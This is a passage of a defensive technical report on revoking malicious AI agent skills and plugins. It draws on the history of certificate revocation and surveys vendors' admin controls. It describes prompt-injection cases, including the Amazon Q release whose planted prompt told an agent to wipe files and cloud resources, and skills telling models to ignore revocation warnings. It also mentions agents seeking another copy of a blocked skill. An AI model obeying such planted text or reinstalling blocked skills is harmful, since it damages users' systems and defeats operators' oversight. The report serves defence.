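When these parties disagree, the one closest to the running agent usually prevails. If a registry blocks a skill but the author insists it's safe, users can still install it from the author's repository. If an author withdraws a harmless skill, perhaps to sell it instead, an employer with its own copy can technically keep using it, whatever the licence allows. But if the maker of the host program blocks the skill, the employer has to persuade the maker to unblock it or switch programs. A court can also forbid a revocation, as DigiCert found.

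A workable default is for operators to obey a suspension from any party with authority over the item, and to restart only when that party or an appeal reviewer lifts it. This favours safety, but it means any of several parties could halt the same fleet by mistake.

### False alarms and abusive reports

In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) describes running NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner on 53 installed skills. The scanner marked 15 as "do not install", nearly all of them official plugins from the makers of tools Churchill's firm used. One of the 15 contained a warning to agents about folder names such as "ignore previous instructions". The scanner matched the quoted phrase and reported the warning as an attack.

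Churchill's test shows that the scanner flags harmless code. It doesn't support Churchill's conclusion that the scanner also catches real threats, because the collection contained no known malicious skill. The test gives a rough false-alarm rate of 15 in 53, or 28%. NVIDIA estimates that one skill in twenty is probably malicious. If the scanner caught every one of those, a scan of 1,000 skills would flag 50 malicious skills and about 270 harmless ones, so a flagged skill would have a 16% chance of being malicious. That is above the 4% threshold for suspending the skill in the invented example and far below the 94% threshold for revoking it. Churchill advises against any automatic blocking, which is right for tools that people depend on all day. For a little-used skill, a short automatic suspension while someone reads the flagged line may do less harm than waiting.

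People can also raise false alarms on purpose. A competitor might report a rival's skill from dozens of accounts, so the number of complaints is weak evidence. The Forum still lists it among the factors that authorities should consider, along with who is complaining. In August 2026, HARICA (2026) published a complaint from someone calling themselves Jon Doe, who demanded revocations covering more than 730,000 names based on one sentence in HARICA's policy. Whatever the motive, a strict rule let a stranger threaten a great many websites. Authorities may also abuse the power to revoke. A DigiCert representative wrote in the 2024 discussion that some authorities had tried to use revocation to keep customers.

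A registry can reduce this risk by asking for evidence that its staff can check, such as the file's hash and the exact line that causes harm. It can then base suspensions on that evidence, regardless of how many people complain.

### Stolen keys, shared keys and appeals

A host program that obeys revocation messages needs proof of who sent them. The usual proof is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. A thief who gets the key can use the recall system to stop the fleet. In the fleet of 10,000 agents, a forged revocation of an essential skill would stop the 9,500 connected agents within four hours, while the 500 that had lost contact would keep working.

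Threshold signing makes such a theft harder. The operator splits the key into, say, five shares held by different people. Any three of them can jointly produce a valid signature without ever assembling the whole key, but a thief with only two shares can't sign anything. If each share independently has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance of a thief getting at least three is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. Threshold signing can also be quicker in an emergency. If each person has a 90% chance of answering within the hour, at least three of the five will answer 99% of the time.

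Both figures assume that the key shares are independent. Five shares on laptops that one administrator manages offer little more protection than one key. Threshold signing doesn't prevent honest mistakes either, because the same forged evidence can convince all three signers. A company might therefore let one person order a 12-hour suspension, which that person can't renew, but require three signatures for a revocation. A thief with one share could then cause up to 12 hours of disruption, but not a permanent loss.

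Appeals can correct mistaken revocations. The publisher needs to see the evidence, and someone who had no part in the original decision needs to review it by a set deadline. Whether the skill stays suspended during the appeal depends on the same comparison of *p* with *S*/*H*, updated with what the appeal has revealed. Appeals work better if the first step was a suspension, because a registry can restore a listing in a minute but can't restore the files or notes that operators deleted on its advice.

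### Legal duties in the European Union

In the EU's AI Act (2024), *withdrawal*, which corresponds to removal, means preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. *Recall*, which is closer to revocation, means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. *Corrective action* is broader and includes repairing the system so that it complies with the law.

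A provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must take corrective action immediately once it has reason to think the system breaks the rules. It must also inform its distributors and the organisations using the system. A national authority can order a correction, withdrawal or recall and set a deadline of at most 15 working days. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a provider that refuses.

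The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers hardware and software sold in the EU. It takes its definition of recall from general product law, where it means the return of a product that has already reached its user. That definition suits a faulty router better than a text file with thousands of copies. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers whose products fail the Act's security requirements will have to correct, withdraw or recall them. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, and to inform affected users.

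This Act will normally cover the maker of a commercial host program that people install, but not a hobbyist who gives away a skill, because it applies to commercial activity. It is less clear whether the Act covers paid skills, since it defines software as computer code and many skills are entirely ordinary prose.

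## Telling agents what has been revoked

Revoking an item protects nobody until the revocation reaches the programs that hold the item. In a fleet of thousands of agents, software must be able to verify the revocation message and act on it without a person reading it. Browser makers and certificate authorities have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and most of their methods failed, often for reasons that also apply to agents.

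### What a website certificate contains

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website sends its certificate, a file that ties the site's address to a public key. The certificate also contains a serial number, start and end dates, and the signature of the authority that issued it. Every browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. The browser also checks that the site holds the secret key that matches the public one. Anyone who steals the secret key can pose as the site until the certificate's end date.

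Revoking a certificate doesn't alter it. APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, points out in *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) that the revocation exists only as a separate record. A browser that never receives this record can still accept the certificate. Installed skills have the same problem, because the file on the laptop doesn't change when the registry revokes the skill.

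### Downloaded lists

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). The authority publishes a signed file containing the serial number of every unexpired certificate it has revoked, the date of each revocation, and the times when the list was published and the next is due. A browser finds the list's address in the certificate, downloads the file, checks the signature and dates, and searches for the certificate's serial number. Downloading the list reveals little about the user, because one list covers thousands of sites.

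The main drawback of revocation lists is their size. Let's Encrypt (2022) compared a large list to a whole film. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, published in August 2025, the certificate authorities that Firefox accepts maintain about 3,000 lists totalling 300 megabytes. Authorities also pay to deliver the lists. In 2014, many site owners replaced their certificates because of Heartbleed, a software flaw that could expose secret keys. Cloudflare, a content delivery company, estimated that the resulting revocations added $400,000 to one authority's monthly bill (cited in Schanck's *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, 2025).

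Lists also go out of date. In April 2026, APNIC downloaded one from Let's Encrypt that was due to be replaced nine days after it was issued. A browser that kept its copy until then could accept a revoked certificate for up to nine days. Browsers stopped fetching these lists while opening a page because the download took too long.

### Online status checks

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the long list with a query about a single certificate. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the authority's server and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". A "good" answer confirms only that the authority has not revoked that serial number, and the authority may never have issued a certificate with that number.

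Each check delays the page. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012), Google engineer Adam Langley put the median delay at about 300 milliseconds and the mean at nearly a second. Mozilla later measured a median of 100 milliseconds. The check also reveals to the authority which site a person at a particular internet address is visiting. Most of these requests are unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read them too.

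The online answers can also be out of date, because authorities prepare them in advance. Ristić found that answers from several popular authorities remained valid for about seven days. Someone with a stolen key can save a "good" answer from before the revocation and reuse it until it expires.

### Failing open and failing closed

A program that gets no answer to a status check can carry on (fail open) or stop (fail closed). Certificate engineers call these soft-fail and hard-fail. Browsers failed open because certificate authorities' servers were unreliable and because hotel networks often block everything except the login page until a guest logs in.

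Langley objected that this protects users only when nobody is attacking them. To exploit a stolen website key, an attacker must first intercept the victim's traffic, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the status check as well. He compared the check to a seat belt "that snaps when you crash". But Kirk Hall, who represented a certificate authority, argued in CA/Browser Forum's *Certificate lifetimes* (2017) that if browsers got an answer to 90% of their status checks, users would still be much safer than with no check.

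Hall's figure is reasonable when checks fail by chance. If one check in ten fails at random, the browser catches 90% of the revoked certificates it meets, but it catches none if an attacker chooses which checks fail.

A break-in at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in the summer of 2011 exposed several of these weaknesses together. The attacker issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites that somebody used to intercept the connections of people in Iran. For most of August, the victims' browsers reached DigiNotar's status server, but the server returned "good" because DigiNotar had not yet revoked the certificate. These checks leaked information about users' browsing to DigiNotar, and the server's logs became the best available record of the victims. Fox-IT, the firm that investigated, later used the logs to count about 300,000 affected internet addresses,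 nearly all in Iran.

DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate on 29 August, but the attacker could have kept using it by blocking browsers' revocation checks. DigiNotar also couldn't list every false certificate, because it had no complete record of what the attacker had issued. On 1 September its server began to return "revoked" by default for any serial number it did not recognise. Browser makers released new versions that rejected all DigiNotar certificates rather than rely on this change. The security analyst Clausing says they use this remedy in major breaches partly because browsers fail open, meaning that they accept a certificate when they can't complete the check.

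In February 2012, all the major desktop browsers still checked online for revoked certificates, according to ImperialViolet. In March 2022, APNIC directed 16.5 million browser sessions to a site with a revoked certificate and counted how many completed the connection. Only about 21% detected the revocation, according to APNIC's *What's going on with certificate revocation?* (2022). Most of the rest were on platforms such as Android and Windows, where Chrome did not make the check.

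Failing closed would have stopped the attacker from gaining anything by blocking the check, but it would also have made every site depend on the status server. Langley warned in ImperialViolet (2011) that a single authority's outage could then make large parts of the web unreachable. Failing closed would also give attackers a reason to overload the server. If the status service for the fleet of 10,000 agents went down for six hours and every agent failed closed, agents would reach their next scheduled check after two hours on average and lose the remaining four. The fleet would lose 40,000 agent-hours of work, even if none of its skills were bad.

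An attacker is usually less able to block the first revocation check on a skill than a check on a website. Langley's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014) makes an exception for signed programs and documents, because someone who emails a malicious file usually has no control over the recipient's network. The same applies to a stranger who publishes a skill. A check before the skill first runs will normally get through, so it is useful even if the host program fails open. Later checks are much weaker, because once the skill has run a program on the machine, that program may be able to block the status service.

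### Status attached by the server

With stapling, the website's server fetches the signed OCSP answer and sends it to the browser with the certificate. The browser no longer has to contact the authority, so there is no extra delay and the authority learns nothing about the visitor. The authority also has far fewer requests to answer.

APNIC questions the point of stapling, since an honest server that learns its certificate is void could stop using it. A thief's server can leave out the stapled answer, and a browser that fails open will accept the certificate anyway. Must-Staple, a marker inside the certificate, was meant to close that gap by requiring the browser to refuse the connection unless a fresh answer comes with it. The thief could then use a saved "good" answer for a few days at most.

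Must-Staple needed support from both browsers and servers and got too little from either. Firefox enforced it, but Chrome and Safari did not. Ristić suggests that poor support for stapling in Apache and Nginx, two widely used web servers, may have discouraged Chrome and Safari, because a server that handled stapling badly would have made its own site unreachable. APNIC also found no benefit from ordinary stapling in its 2022 measurements, in which the revoked certificate was detected in 20% of 15.7 million sessions.

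Let's Encrypt stopped issuing Must-Staple certificates in May 2025 and turned off its OCSP service on 6 August. At its peak that year, the service handled 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Aas gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who visited which site, but it could have kept them by accident, or a government could have forced it to. The cost of running the service was another reason.

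Closing a status service can also cause trouble. In *Intent to End OCSP Service*, Let's Encrypt expected no effect on browsers but warned that some other software might have problems. Google's certificate authority postponed the shutdown of its own OCSP service to 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time to stop depending on it (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025). A company that builds agents around a registry's status service should find out who has promised to keep it running.

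### Lists that come with the browser

In 2012, Google replaced Chrome's online revocation checks with lists called CRLSets. Google collects the certificate authorities' revocation lists (CRLs), selects some of the entries and sends them to every copy of Chrome through its update system. The browser then searches its own copy, so no authority learns which sites the user visits. If an update fails to arrive, Chrome keeps using its old list. To exploit this, an attacker has to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, whereas defeating an online check requires blocking traffic only during the attack.

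The weakness of CRLSets is that they omit most revocations. Mozilla counted about 35,000 entries in a recent set, roughly 1% of the four million revocations then in force. APNIC, using Langley's published tool, found only 1,081 in April 2026. Outsiders can't easily explain the difference because, according to Chromium's *CRLSets*, Google does not publish how it compiles them. Chrome does aim to block certificates with stolen keys within 24 to 48 hours, provided the certificate authority has recorded the theft as the reason for revocation.

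Firefox uses a list called OneCRL to revoke intermediate certificates, which authorities use to sign the certificates of individual sites. Revoking an intermediate certificate invalidates every certificate under it, so a short list can cover many sites. *Approaches to certificate revocation* reports that OneCRL has about 1,600 entries and changes slowly. Mozilla needed something much larger for the certificates of individual sites.

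### How CRLite fits millions of revocations into a few megabytes

In *CRLite* (2017), Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues proposed sending browsers every revocation in compressed form. Mozilla's first version was too large, and by mid-2024 it would have required each user to download about 26 megabytes every ten days. Schanck, an engineer at Mozilla, then redesigned the compression. Mozilla released the new version to all desktop users with Firefox 137 in April 2025 and later extended CRLite to Android.

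The method requires a complete list of existing certificates. Authorities record new certificates in public logs, which Mozilla's server reads along with all the CRLs. On 31 October 2024 the server had records of 903 million valid certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. It builds a rough filter that matches every revoked certificate but also some valid ones. An error rate of one in 64 would produce about 14 million false matches. Because the server has the complete list, it can find all the false matches in advance and build a second filter that separates them from the true ones.

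The rough filter takes six bits for each revoked certificate, since each extra bit halves the error rate and 2⁶ = 64. The second filter takes one bit for each of the 22.7 million matches:

8.7 million × 6 + 22.7 million × 1 ≈ 75 million bits, or 9.4 megabytes.

Some authorities revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others, so Schanck treated each issuer separately, which reduced the real file to 7.0 megabytes. By August 2025, when fewer revoked certificates remained in force, it had shrunk to 4 megabytes. Firefox downloads a full copy every 45 days and a small update every 12 hours, which averages 300 kilobytes a day. Schanck estimated 150 kilobytes a day for updates every 48 hours and 493 for updates every six hours, though the faster scheme also included more frequent full copies.

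Among users of Firefox's test version, CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% involved certificates missing from the downloaded files, probably because they were new or came from private authorities, and 2% came from users who had not downloaded any files.

CRLite has also missed revoked certificates. In one case, a fault at Mozilla left out one issuer's revocation lists. Mozilla fixed it after a user reported that Firefox still accepted a certificate two days after it was revoked for a stolen key. In April 2026, APNIC revoked a new certificate as a test, and Firefox, Chrome and Safari all still accepted it 48 hours later. CRLite leaves out roughly the most recent day of certificates, because the public logs may take 24 hours to show them. Adding 12 hours for the next update explains a delay of about 36 hours, but not 48. A test of one certificate can't show how common such misses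 are, but it does show that the maker of a list meant to be complete needs to test it regularly by revoking items on purpose.

A mass revocation also makes the file larger just when users most need it. Schanck considers an authority with 180 million certificates that normally accounts for 0.3 megabytes of the file. If it had to revoke a week's output of 14 million certificates, its share would grow to 10.6 megabytes. Mozilla would like authorities to label revocations more clearly so that it can treat urgent ones differently. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, proposes two classes, one for security problems such as stolen keys and one for routine changes such as a site closing. About half of all revocations are now issued without a reason, so Mozilla can't safely drop the routine ones.

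### Revoking everything below a minimum version

A list can also be short because each entry covers many items. Secure Boot, a feature of most PCs, lets an operating system start only if its first programs carry an accepted signature. The computer keeps its list of forbidden programs in a memory chip on the circuit board, where it typically has 32 kilobytes.

In July 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the program that starts most Linux systems. Each Linux distributor had built and signed its own copies, so blocking the flawed ones required listing three certificates and about 150 hashes. Those entries used 10 kilobytes, nearly a third of the space available for the list.

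Linux developers responded with Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Every boot program carries its component's name and a generation number inside the signed file. The maintainers raise the number only when they fix a flaw serious enough that older copies should stop running. To revoke them, the maintainers publish one line, such as "GRUB, generation 2 or later". A small program that runs first compares the numbers and blocks anything older, including copies that nobody has listed individually.

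The same breadth makes mistakes more harmful. In August 2024, a Windows update raised the minimum on some computers that also had Linux installed, and older Linux systems on them would no longer start. Microsoft had intended the update to skip computers with Linux, but its software failed to detect some of them.

A minimum generation would suit skills whose flaws are honest mistakes. The publisher of the travel-booking skill that puts unchecked text into system commands could fix it, raise its generation number and revoke every earlier version in one line. But this works only for copies that keep the original name, and the signature has to cover the number or anyone could edit it. It doesn't protect against a malicious publisher, who can sign a bad skill with any number. In the Paperclip campaign the harmless version came before the malicious one, so a minimum generation would have blocked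 the harmless copies instead of the malicious ones until someone trustworthy released a newer version.

### A signed revocation list for skills

A revocation list for skills could reuse most of a CRL's structure. It would need a few more ways to identify items, because a skill has no serial number that survives copying.

| Field | What the host program or operator does with it |
|---|---|
| Hash of each bad file | Finds exact copies under any name |
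| Publisher, name and minimum generation | Blocks old versions of an honest skill |
| Outside addresses | Finds edited copies and blocks pages that have changed |
| Reason | Separates theft from defects and routine withdrawals |
| Action | Warns, suspends or revokes |
| Time the item turned bad | Shows which sessions and keys to examine |
| Safe replacement, if any | Lets work continue |
| List number and due date of the next list | Rejects old lists and reveals missing ones |
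| Signature | Proves who issued the list |

The list number lets a host program detect when an attacker replays an old list whose signature is still genuine. A program that has accepted list 57 should refuse list 56. If list 58 is overdue, the program should warn its operator that it may be missing revocations.

A list of revoked skills doesn't yet need CRLite's compression. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so one hash for each of the 48,682 skills that Li, Guo and colleagues found on ClawHub would fit in 1.6 megabytes. The 1,184 malicious skills of ClawHub's largest campaign would take 38 kilobytes. Even with several files and versions for each skill, the list would be small enough that a host program could download all of it and search it locally, so the registry would not learn which skills a company uses.

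The host program should check whether a skill has been revoked, because it can compute hashes and verify signatures before the model reads anything. A model that reads "this skill has been revoked" in its context can't tell whether the sentence came from the registry or from a competitor's web page. A malicious skill may also instruct the model to ignore such warnings. It still makes sense for the host program to tell the model why it blocked a skill, because an agent that sees only an unexplained error may look for another copy and install it.

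The check can only catch what was revoked before it runs. A check at installation would have passed the Paperclip skills between 5 and 11 July, when they were still clean. A second check when a session loads its skills catches anything revoked since installation, but it has to run before the skills' names and descriptions enter the system prompt. It doesn't help sessions that are already running, and some agents run for days.

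Checking before each action closes that gap, and with a local list it takes very little time. Firefox takes about ten microseconds to search each CRLite file. At that speed, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would spend two milliseconds an hour searching, compared with 20 seconds if it made a 100-millisecond online check each time. But a skill's text mixes with everything else in the context, so the host program can't reliably identify which actions the skill influenced. If a revocation arrives during a session in which the agent has read the skill, the host program should end the whole session.

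Operators can also choose between failing open and failing closed based on what the agent is about to do. If the list is overdue, an agent might keep reading documents and drafting text but stop before it pays an invoice, deletes files or uses a password. An outage would then interrupt only the most dangerous work.

### What the registries publish

Neither ClawHub nor skills.sh appears to offer a signed list of this kind. Both withdraw a skill mainly by hiding or deleting its listing. A host program that checks for the listing can't distinguish between a skill the author renamed, one the author lost interest in, and one the registry found to steal passwords. ClawHub already computes a hash for every bundle, so it has much of the information a list would need.

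The VirusTotal add-on for OpenClaw comes closest to an online status check. It sends a skill's hash to VirusTotal and gets back a verdict. The hash of a public skill identifies that skill, so VirusTotal can learn that someone at the sender's IP address has it. The same kind of leak led Let's Encrypt to give up OCSP.

The official MCP registry, which lists tool servers, marks each version of a server as active, deprecated or deleted. It also lets other catalogues request just the records that have changed since they last checked. A company could build a revocation feed from this. But the protocol does not require a host program to check the status, so an installed server can keep running after its entry changes to "deleted".

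Older software catalogues have similar gaps. On PyPI, a publisher can "yank" a faulty release, after which installers skip it unless a user asks for that exact version. PyPI's staff can also quarantine a whole project so that nobody can install it while they investigate. Neither step notifies machines that already have the package. The npm tool can check a project's installed JavaScript packages against a database of known problems, but somebody has to run or schedule the check. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor is a better model because it downloads a list of malicious extensions and automatically uninstalls them.

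### The agents that no message reaches

Faster delivery helps less than these comparisons might suggest. In the example fleet, the 500 unreachable agents account for 84,000 of the 103,000 agent-hours of exposure, or 82%. Changing how often the connected agents get news affects only the smaller part:

| How connected agents get the news | Average delay | Exposure of the 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Check every five minutes | 2.5 minutes | about 400 agent-hours |
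| Check every four hours | 2 hours | 19,000 agent-hours |
| New list every 12 hours, as with CRLite | 6 hours | 57,000 agent-hours |
| Saved answers valid for a week, as with OCSP | 3.5 days | 798,000 agent-hours |

Week-old answers about what has been revoked are too out of date. Checking every five minutes instead of every four hours would require 48 times as many requests but reduce the fleet's total exposure by only 18%.

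For a fleet of *N* agents, let *u* be the share that loses contact, *T* the hours between checks and *D* the hours until the last unreachable agent returns. If contact times are evenly spread and agents fail open, then

exposure = *N*(1 − *u*)*T*/2 + *NuD*/2.

The two parts are equal when *u* = *T*/(*T* + *D*). With checks every four hours and absences of up to 14 days (336 hours), *u* is 4/340, or 1.2%. Once more than about 120 of the 10,000 agents are out of contact, they cause most of the exposure.

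Failing closed would stop the 500 agents at their next scheduled check, after two hours on average. Their exposure would fall from 84,000 agent-hours to 1,000, and the fleet's total to 20,000. This would avoid 83,000 agent-hours of exposure per recall, but each six-hour outage of the status service would lose 40,000 agent-hours of work. If an hour of exposure did as much damage as an hour of lost work, failing closed would be worthwhile with up to two such outages per recall. It could be worth many more outages for a skill that steals passwords, but probably not even one for a skill that formats dates badly.

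An operator that can't accept those outages can still look for agents that have gone silent. A public registry that distributes lists anonymously can't do this, but an employer can record when each of its machines last received a list. If its staff found and stopped every silent agent within two days, the 500 would produce about 22,000 agent-hours of exposure instead of 84,000, a larger reduction than checking more often could ever achieve.

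## Removing or replacing what is installed

After a revocation notice, a bad skill can still run until a program on the machine disables, deletes or replaces it. The distributor usually has no right to log in to that machine, so it depends on a program the user installed earlier, which contacts the distributor on a schedule and acts on the response. Mozilla can turn off an extension on a user's laptop because the copy of Firefox installed there regularly checks with Mozilla and disables the extension. Most people who publish a skill have no such program on users' machines and can only ask users to delete the skill's folder.

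### How browsers and editors disable an extension

An extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser or code editor. As with skills, strangers write most of them. Firefox has had a blocklist for extensions for nearly twenty years, and it works like this:

1. Mozilla's reviewers decide that an extension is malicious or dangerously faulty. They record its identifier and the affected versions, and choose either a hard block, which the user can't override, or a soft block, which the user can.
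2. Mozilla signs the list and publishes it in a compressed form based on the same idea as CRLite.
3. Each copy of Firefox asks for changes about once a day and checks the signature before accepting them.
4. Firefox compares the list with the installed extensions and turns off any match, which stops running immediately. Its files stay on the disk.
5. Firefox tells the user what it turned off and why.

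Mozilla can undo a mistaken block by deleting the blocklist entry, because the add-on's files stay on the user's computer. Chrome follows a similar procedure, and doesn't let users turn malware extensions back on.

Visual Studio Code checks Microsoft's list of malicious extensions every few minutes while it is open, then uninstalls any match and asks the user to restart. That is faster but harder to reverse. In February 2025 Microsoft removed Material Theme this way, a set of colour schemes with nearly nine million installs, after two researchers reported suspicious code. The code was harmless, and Microsoft apologised and restored the extension in March. A soft block during those weeks would have protected users just as well and left the files in place.

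A system for blocking software remotely can also disable it when nobody has decided to block anything. In May 2019 Mozilla failed to renew a certificate that Firefox needed to verify extensions, and Firefox turned off nearly all of its users' extensions, including password managers. Mozilla sent the first fix through a separate channel that it normally used for experiments. An operator that can disable skills remotely needs a second way to reach its agents, in case the first one causes the problem.

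Browser extensions are easier to remove than skills because each has a fixed identifier and the browser can unload its code. People can rename a skill when they copy it, and a host program can't remove the skill's text from a model's context after loading it.

### The Amazon Q release of July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent, and its extension for Visual Studio Code had nearly a million installs in July 2025. That month an outsider used an overly permissive access token in the project's build system to add a prompt to the extension's public code. The prompt instructed an agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon didn't notice the prompt and released it in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. Visual Studio Code then installed that version for users with automatic updates turned on.

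Security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July. Amazon cancelled the stolen credentials, deleted the prompt from the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 from distribution and released a clean version, 1.85.0, the next day. According to Amazon, a syntax error had kept the prompt from running, so no customer lost anything.

Amazon could fix most machines without asking anyone because the automatic updates that had spread the prompt also replaced it. A user who had installed 1.84.0 and then turned updates off would have kept that version. As in the Paperclip campaign, withdrawal was much faster than detection. It took about a day, after nobody at Amazon had noticed the prompt for six days.

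### What an administrator can switch off

Anthropic's agent products have some of the most detailed controls among those with public documentation, but these controls still leave several kinds of copy in place. The broadest control, described in Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization*, lets the owner of a company account turn Skills off. Claude Code then stops receiving skills and plugins from that account and removes the ones it has already received. Because this removes good skills along with the bad one, it makes sense mainly when the owner doesn't yet know which skill is bad.

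To remove a single plugin, the owner can delete it from the company's marketplace or mark it "Not available". A change to that setting reaches each member at their next session or plugin refresh. On Enterprise plans, however, a group's own setting overrides the company-wide one, and a member of several groups gets the most permissive of their settings. If an owner marks a plugin "Not available" for the whole company, it can therefore keep running for an engineering group that has it set to "Required". Deleting the plugin also clears the group settings, so deletion is safer in a recall.

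Many companies keep their plugins in a code repository that Anthropic's service copies from. Copying can take up to 30 minutes, and if it fails, members keep the last version that worked. Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of whether a change pushed directly to the repository starts a copy automatically, so the owner should start one by hand and check the result.

An outside publisher has much less power. A publisher that deletes a plugin from its marketplace can also record the removal in the marketplace's catalogue file. If it does, according to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, Claude Code removes the plugin from the user's settings at the next start and tells the user that the publisher removed it. Anthropic doesn't mention deleting the plugin's files. Without the record, the user gets a "plugin not found" error, which doesn't show whether the plugin was malicious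 or had only been renamed.

The user's machine also has to fetch the new catalogue before a removal can take effect. Claude Code does this automatically for most of Anthropic's own marketplaces, but automatic updates are off by default for others. A publisher might record a removal correctly and still reach only the users who refresh the catalogue.

Claude Code refuses to install or update anything from a blocked marketplace, even if the user added the marketplace before the block. This prevents new installations, but it also prevents users who already have a bad version from getting the repaired one. In Anthropic's chat and Cowork apps, the block list applies only when somebody adds a marketplace, so marketplaces added before the block remain until someone removes them. The block list does not cover files that users upload themselves.

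| Where the copy is | What gets rid of it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Synced from the company's account | The owner deletes the plugin or turns Skills off | A company-wide "Not available", if a group has its own setting |
| Installed from an outside marketplace | The user uninstalls it, or removes the marketplace and with it every plugin from there | Blocking the marketplace |
| A folder in the user's own skills directory | Someone deletes the folder | Any uninstall command |
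| A folder in a shared project | Someone deletes it from the repository and each colleague fetches the change | Deleting one person's copy |
| Built into a container image | An administrator rebuilds the image | Removing its marketplace on a running machine |

A container image is a saved copy of a software setup that companies use to start new machines. Claude Code never updates plugins in such an image, and at each start it replaces the user's list of marketplaces with the image's. A fleet that starts a thousand machines a day from one image could reinstall a bad plugin on each of them after the fleet's owner thought it was gone.

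Anthropic notes that machines don't sync plugins from the company's account if they sign in with an API key or use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. Many unattended agents run this way. Their plugins were installed by other means, so the account's plugin settings don't affect them.

### Sessions that are already running

Updating a plugin doesn't change the version that a running Claude Code session has loaded. The old files stay on disk for seven days after an update or uninstall so that other open sessions don't fail. Anthropic warns that disabling a plugin doesn't stop its monitors, which are background commands that send their output to the model. They run until the session ends.

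A skill doesn't drop out of a long session on its own either. When a conversation outgrows the model's context, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. According to Anthropic, it then puts the text of any loaded skills back in, though it shortens large ones. This keeps the agent from losing useful instructions halfway through a job, but it also means that an operator can't wait for a bad skill to disappear and has to end the session.

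Resuming an old session can bring a plugin back. A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, reported in *Disabled plugin slash commands still appear in Cursor CLI / menu* that a disabled plugin's commands still appeared, especially after resuming an earlier conversation. The user had disabled the plugin by editing Cursor's internal database, having found no supported way to do it from the command line, so this may not happen with the normal controls. An operator can easily test for it by disabling a test plugin, resuming a session that used it, and checking what the agent can still use.

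### Controls in other agent products

OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, and the owner removes a plugin by running a command on each one. The uninstaller leaves behind one setting that marks the plugin as disabled. Without it, according to OpenClaw, the program's startup repair might find another setting that still refers to the plugin and reinstall it. Any automatic repair tool needs a similar record, or it will undo recalls. OpenClaw's command for updating everything at once skips plugins whose install records point to a local folder that the program can no longer match to a source. The command reports the plugins it skips, and an administrator has to read that report to learn which machines still have the old version.

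Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, has a page for each plugin that lists where a customer has installed it and which other items require it. According to Cognition, people with the right permissions can also uninstall the plugin from that page. Few products combine inventory and removal in one place.

Cursor users have reported failures in both removing and loading plugins. One reported in *There is no way to remove a broken custom plugin* that a marketplace with missing parts stayed in the editor even after the user deleted Cursor's folders. In *Cloud env is not loading team plugins (at all)*, Cursor's staff confirmed that the first cloud session after a plugin update started with no plugins because the service was still preparing the new version. If the plugin contained a company's safety rules, that session ran without them. These are individual bugs that Cursor may have fixed since,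 but the second is a good reason to check what the first session after a recall loads.

The large software companies also control what they host much better than what users copy. In early 2026 OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, read skills from ordinary folders in the user's home directory and in the project, and a user switched one off by editing a settings file and restarting. Google's Gemini CLI copied an extension to the user's machine and replaced that copy only when the user ran an update or had chosen automatic updates. Microsoft gave employers the strongest control over local copies, through a list of allowed extensions for Visual Studio Code. The editor disables any installed extension or version that isn't on the list. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can block an agent for every user in the company, because the agent runs on Microsoft's servers. Neither control applies to a SKILL.md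 file that an employee has pasted into a project folder.

An administrator can sometimes disable only the dangerous part of what is installed. According to Anthropic, administrators of company deployments of Claude Desktop can install tool servers on every device and set each tool to allow, ask or block. If a server has one faulty tool for deleting records and nine harmless ones, blocking the faulty tool interrupts much less work than removing the whole server.

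### Why waiting for authors fails

When nobody can remove a skill remotely, people usually hope that its author will publish a repaired version. In their study of ClawHub, Li and colleagues tested whether this happens. In March 2026 they found 1,555 skills that depended on outside software with a publicly known flaw. Six months later they rescanned the 1,279 that were still listed.

They counted each combination of a skill and a known flaw separately and could determine what had happened to 16,153 of them. Of these, 88.7% were still there. Skill authors had upgraded or removed the faulty software in 1.7%. The rest had gone for other reasons, presumably in part because many skills name software without a version, so a later scan picks a newer release. Most of the skill authors had not abandoned their skills but were publishing updates without fixing the flaws. By then, 55% of the affected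 skills had a new version, compared with 43% of all skills on ClawHub.

Skill authors seem more likely to have been unaware of the flaws than to have found them hard to fix. When a flaw was already public at the time a skill was published, a repaired release of the software existed 98.6% of the time, and often the author only had to change a version number.

The 1.7% probably makes authors as a group look worse than they are, because it counts flaws while the 55% counts skills. In March, five authors accounted for 86% of the places where a Python skill specified an exact, vulnerable version. They had published their skills with a list of everything installed on their own computers, and one had copied the same 127-item list into 40 skills. A few authors who never clean up their lists can therefore outweigh hundreds who do. A registry could clear much of the backlog by contacting those five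 authors.

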